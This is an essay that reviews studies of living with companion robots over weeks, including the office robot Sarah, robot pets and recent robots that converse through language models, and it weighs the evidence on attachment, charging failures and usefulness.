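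There is still little good evidence on memory in physical robots. According to *Not Forgotten* (2026), no earlier study had used a validated questionnaire to have the same people compare a robot with memory and one without. Its experiment made that comparison with a humanoid head called Kim, but participants watched the robot on video. *Not Forgotten* also warns that a forgetful robot may disappoint people more than a less human-like machine would, because its body leads them to expect more of it.

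## Did people grow attached to companion robots over weeks, and what got in the way?

Most people in the identity experiments met a companion only once or twice. LIREC had set out to learn what happens after those first meetings. In 2012, Aylett's group put its office robot, Sarah, in a room with five people for three weeks. Deshmukh and colleagues published the full results in 2018.

A companion could succeed over several weeks in three ways. People might like it, which a rating scale can measure. They might feel they have company while it is there. Or they might become attached to it, so that they want to keep it and would miss it if it went. Liking and a feeling of company can both arise in a first meeting, so they are poor evidence of attachment.

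### Three weeks with Sarah

The participants were two women and three men, aged 22 to 51, who all worked at the university. They moved their desks into the robot's office and did their normal jobs there three to five days a week. They kept diaries, and the researchers interviewed each of them before the study, after the first week and at the end. Sarah ran autonomously for 15 working days, apart from five navigation failures that the researchers each fixed within minutes.

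Sarah carried out 621 tasks, about 41 a day, and drove 1.35 km in total. While people were at their desks, the robot spent only 3.8% of the time on tasks, 41.1% waiting at its home position and 55.1% on the charger, where it faced the wall.

Participants noticed Sarah's charging more than anything the robot did once charged. One complained of "hours and hours of charging", after which the robot delivered messages and returned to the charger. The same person said some messages and calendar reminders never arrived. Another found it an effort to walk over to the robot's tablet on the way to get a coffee. A third recalled a day when Sarah hardly moved and described the robot as "having a bad day".

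The researchers ran 440 participant comments through software that scores sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Of the 109 negative comments, 25 were about charging, eight in the second week and 17 in the third. Deshmukh and colleagues infer that frustration grew over time. They may be right, but the third-week figure probably includes the final interview, in which people looked back over the whole study and may have talked more. The paper does not give the total number of comments for each week.

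Of the negative comments, 84 were about something other than charging. The paper's percentages imply that about 227 comments, just over half, were positive. Participants found the experience fun but a little underwhelming. They had hoped more would happen and were disappointed that Sarah learned so little about their habits.

Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that a robot could learn when people are usually out and charge then, or charge briefly, finish its waiting jobs and return to the charger. This would have helped with the missed messages. But even off the charger, Sarah waited more than ten minutes for every minute it worked, so a better battery would mostly have added waiting time at its home position unless it also had more to do.

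The study did not measure attachment. Participants called the robot, Sarah, "she", as the researchers did in places, but this does not by itself show attachment, since people also call ships "she". The paper doesn't report whether anyone missed the robot afterwards.

### Does it help if the robot apologises?

Robots can spend hours on a charger, so Deshmukh and colleagues tested whether it helps if the robot explains itself. In their Wizard of Oz study, 50 people from the university each marked an exam paper while the robot, Sarah, greeted them, delivered a message and brought them a phone call. In the first session, Sarah drove over to the desk each time. In the second, the robot stayed on its charger and did the same jobs from there. While charging, it spoke in a neutral, direct way to half the participants, and to the other half it said "please" and "sorry" and explained its limitations.

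Afterwards, 32 people (64%) preferred the mobile robot, ten preferred the stationary one and eight had no preference. Politeness made no significant difference to this choice or to how people rated the robot's tasks, usefulness, social presence or politeness. The exception was the statement "I felt in the company of TB" (Team Buddy), where the polite robot scored higher. With so many ratings, one difference could easily be chance.

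The researchers also analysed videos of 30 participants and found that people came significantly closer to the polite robot when it greeted them and when it had a phone call for them. They took this as a sign of comfort. That may be right, but people may also have come closer because the robot explained why it couldn't move, which made it clearer that they had to go to it.

In one contrary result, people who had met the polite robot thought it *more* important that robots move while performing tasks. The paper presents this as support for verbal strategies, but the result hardly suggests that the explanation made anyone more willing to accept a robot that stays put.

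Deshmukh and colleagues overstate their results when they claim in the abstract that explanation, apology and politeness can make a charging robot more acceptable. They admit in the discussion, but not in the abstract, that the social presence ratings contradict this claim and that it needs further work. The evidence that participants preferred the mobile robot is more convincing, although everyone met that version first and some had to walk further to reach the stationary one.

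### From liking to attachment

LIREC's partners ran two longer studies, without Aylett, that came closer to addressing attachment. In the first, *How do you play with a robotic toy animal?* (Fernaeus, Håkansson and colleagues, 2010), six families borrowed Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur, for two to ten months. By their later accounts, living with Pleo fell short of the expectations that had made them want to borrow it. They expected it to work like a toy but also kept comparing it with a real pet.

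Charging annoyed these families too. Deshmukh and colleagues write that Pleo had no battery indicator, and that both adults and children found recharging it slow and frustrating. Unlike Sarah, it could not go to the charger by itself. But charging need not spoil a relationship. They also describe a study of Paro, a robot seal whose charger looks like a baby's dummy and plugs into its mouth. Paro is just as unavailable while it charges, but users felt that they were looking after it.

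The other study looked at whether a companion's movement brings people closer to it. In *Sharing spaces, sharing lives*, Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues had eight people use a mobile and a stationary Sunflower robot over a month and a half. The setting, schedule and age range match those of the five-week migration study, so the two studies' results probably come from the same sessions and are not independent evidence.

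| Measure | Mobile robot | Stationary robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability, out of 5 | 4.38 | 3.93 | Borderline (p = 0.05) |
| Closeness of the relationship, 1 to 6 | 3.75 | 3.25 | Not significant |
| Which robot felt closer (1 = mobile, 3 = neutral, 5 = stationary) | 2.13 | (same question) | Favours mobile (p = 0.02) |

People felt closer to the mobile robot when they compared the two directly, but not reliably when they rated each relationship separately. In their comments, participants described exchanging instructions with the stationary robot. The mobile one followed them about, which felt more like sharing an experience, though they conceded that this had no practical benefit. The result is a little awkward for the idea of migration, because people felt differently about two bodies that housed the same companion.

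Syrdal and colleagues measured liking and closeness only once, at the start of the last session, so their data cannot show whether closeness grew over the six weeks or whether it lasted after people returned to homes without robots.

These studies were long by the standards of the field. *Long-term interactions with social robots*, by Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues, reviews 120 long-term studies from 2003 to 2023, and required only that a study have more than three sessions with the same users across three consecutive days. But even three weeks may be too short. In *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, researchers placed 70 robots in homes for up to six months and questioned users at six points. Opinions of the robot fell at first and later rose, which the researchers attribute to growing familiarity, so a three-week study might end while opinions are still falling. However,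 if disappointed users drop out of a long study, average opinion will rise even if nobody changes their mind.

The best evidence of lasting attachment comes from a robot that had largely stopped being useful. *The robot that stayed*, by Zhao and McEwen, revisited families who had been given a children's reading robot about four years earlier. The children had outgrown its books, but 18 of the 19 families still had it. Some kept it as a memento, and one child called it a little brother. Families also keep outgrown teddy bears, and keeping the robot doesn't mean they still spent time with it. But the finding suggests that daily usefulness, which Sarah clearly lacked, is not the only route to attachment.

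### The argument of *Living with Robots*

Aylett returned to these questions in *Living with Robots*, her 2021 book with Patricia Vargas, another computer scientist. According to Arriagada Bruneau's review, the book argues that novelty leads people to overlook a robot's faults and overestimate its abilities. The hard part is keeping people's interest after the novelty has gone, without the robot becoming repetitive, boring or useless. Sarah's three weeks fit this description quite well.

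Aylett and Vargas see more promise in robots with narrow roles. Their example is Paro, a robot seal designed for people with dementia, which has features that someone without dementia might dislike. Publishers Weekly made the same point in its review of their book *Living with Robots* (2021), saying that robots can be very useful if their makers tailor them to a niche. A narrow role also keeps users' expectations to what the robot can do.

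The book's other main claim is that robots are human artefacts, and that people attribute "degrees of humanness" to them that the robots don't have. Aylett and Vargas therefore reject the idea that robots could have morals or rights. They argue that this idea shifts responsibility from a machine's makers to the machine.

Arriagada Bruneau recommends the book as an introduction but finds this last part thin. Aylett and Vargas write that "People have morals; and machines do not" but, in Arriagada Bruneau's view, never explain why machines could not have them. The reviewer also calls their critique too simplistic and perhaps unfair to researchers working on practical problems, such as how a self-driving car should act.

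The objection is fair but limited. A warning about who gets the blame when a robot does harm doesn't establish what a robot could be, and it would still be a good warning if machines could have morals, since a company can be responsible for what it sells either way. For companion robots, though, Aylett and Vargas need only a weaker claim, that the robots people live with now do not have the feelings their behaviour suggests. For example, Sarah's happy and sad faces expressed the state of a program, and its "bad day" meant that its battery was flat.

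### What has changed since Sarah

Conversation has improved the most. Sarah could not understand speech, but language models have largely removed this obstacle. In *OfficeMate*, Pan, Schömbs and colleagues connected GPT-4 to a mobile robot in a Melbourne university office. The robot could chat, guide visitors, hand out snacks and lead breathing exercises. Seven people each tried it for one session, and most thought such a robot could support well-being at work. One said doing a relaxation exercise with the robot was like having someone to do it with.

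This is evidence that people felt they had company in a first meeting, when the robot was still new to them. Their complaints were about problems that would matter more over three weeks. Two people found the conversation frustrating because the robot replied slowly and they had to speak loudly. Others worried about noise, badly timed jokes and whether their boss would find out what the robot learned.

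Robots' batteries and navigation have improved less than their conversation. In *Designing Robots for Families*, Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026) lent eight families a mobile robot for four days to remind them about things like homework and bedtime. The robot used a language model to converse, and families enjoyed its jokes, stories and answers. But in four homes it failed to dock with its charger, and the battery ran out before anyone noticed. In another, technical problems kept it on the dock throughout. Closed doors, carpets and stairs also caused trouble.

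Xu and colleagues recommend that a robot ask for help when it gets stuck, because silent failures annoyed families more than having to help did. Asking for help is a better use of Sarah's explanations than apologising, because a family told that the robot can't reach its charger can push it there.

Newer robots can also fail for reasons that did not affect Sarah. In *Co-STAR* (2026), nine people had a robot at home for a week to lead daily sessions of cognitive stimulation therapy, a treatment for dementia. They completed 31 sessions, about half the number planned. Technical failures, including lost power and unreliable internet connections, caused eight of the missed sessions. Even so, four of the nine asked to keep the robot for longer.

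Usefulness may be a harder problem than power or movement. Some of Aylett's former collaborators ran into it when they put a robot barista in a housing complex for over-50s in Stockton, England. *Faulty Coffees* (Wilson, Robb and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, whose team included Lim and Hastie but not Aylett. They had planned to test whether a robot that tells stories keeps people's interest for longer. The robot was a talking head that offered residents a free coffee every day for five weeks. Residents named it Basil, after the hotel manager in *Fawlty Towers*.

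The robot served 44 coffees to 32 people, and 23 of them came only once. The coffee machine broke down in the second week. At lunchtime, people had trouble hearing the robot and it had trouble picking up their speech, and the text on the tablet was too small for some residents. Staff had to step in so often that the robot added to their work, and one of them called it a "shiny new toy in the corner".

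Basil did not have to drive anywhere, so it avoided the navigation problems Sarah had. It also had the kind of narrow role that Aylett and Vargas recommend. But the bistro staff could already make coffee, and they made it faster. A narrow role helps only if the robot provides something people can't easily get otherwise. Paro may have this advantage, since many people with dementia cannot look after a live animal.

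*The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of robots in real homes and found similar failures. Poor performance, such as faulty speech recognition, navigation or connections, was a barrier in 23 of them, and robots fell short of users' expectations in 20. People also often lost interest as they got to know what a robot could do. The counts don't measure how serious each problem was, and the review's search for studies ended in July 2024, so many of the robots predate the latest conversational systems.

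Better conversation has brought the difficulty of knowing whom the robot is talking to. *RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes a coffee robot at Johns Hopkins University that took 148 orders over 12 days and used a language model to chat with customers. It was supposed to recognise returning customers by the email address they typed in, but this was so unreliable that the researchers had to work out from video who had come back. The robot also assumed that whoever spoke was the person who had ordered, though people came in groups and others walked past. Identifying people had been much easier for Sarah, which had desk webcams and five regular colleagues.

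People may also attribute more human qualities to a robot that talks well. Three of the families in Xu and colleagues' study described theirs as a friend or family member after four days, and one child wanted to hug it goodbye. In *ELLA* (2026), an eight-day home study of a storytelling robot, a boy called Andrew came to dislike the robot because "she doesn't want to talk to me". According to the logs, he had asked for another story and hadn't got one because of a speech recognition error.
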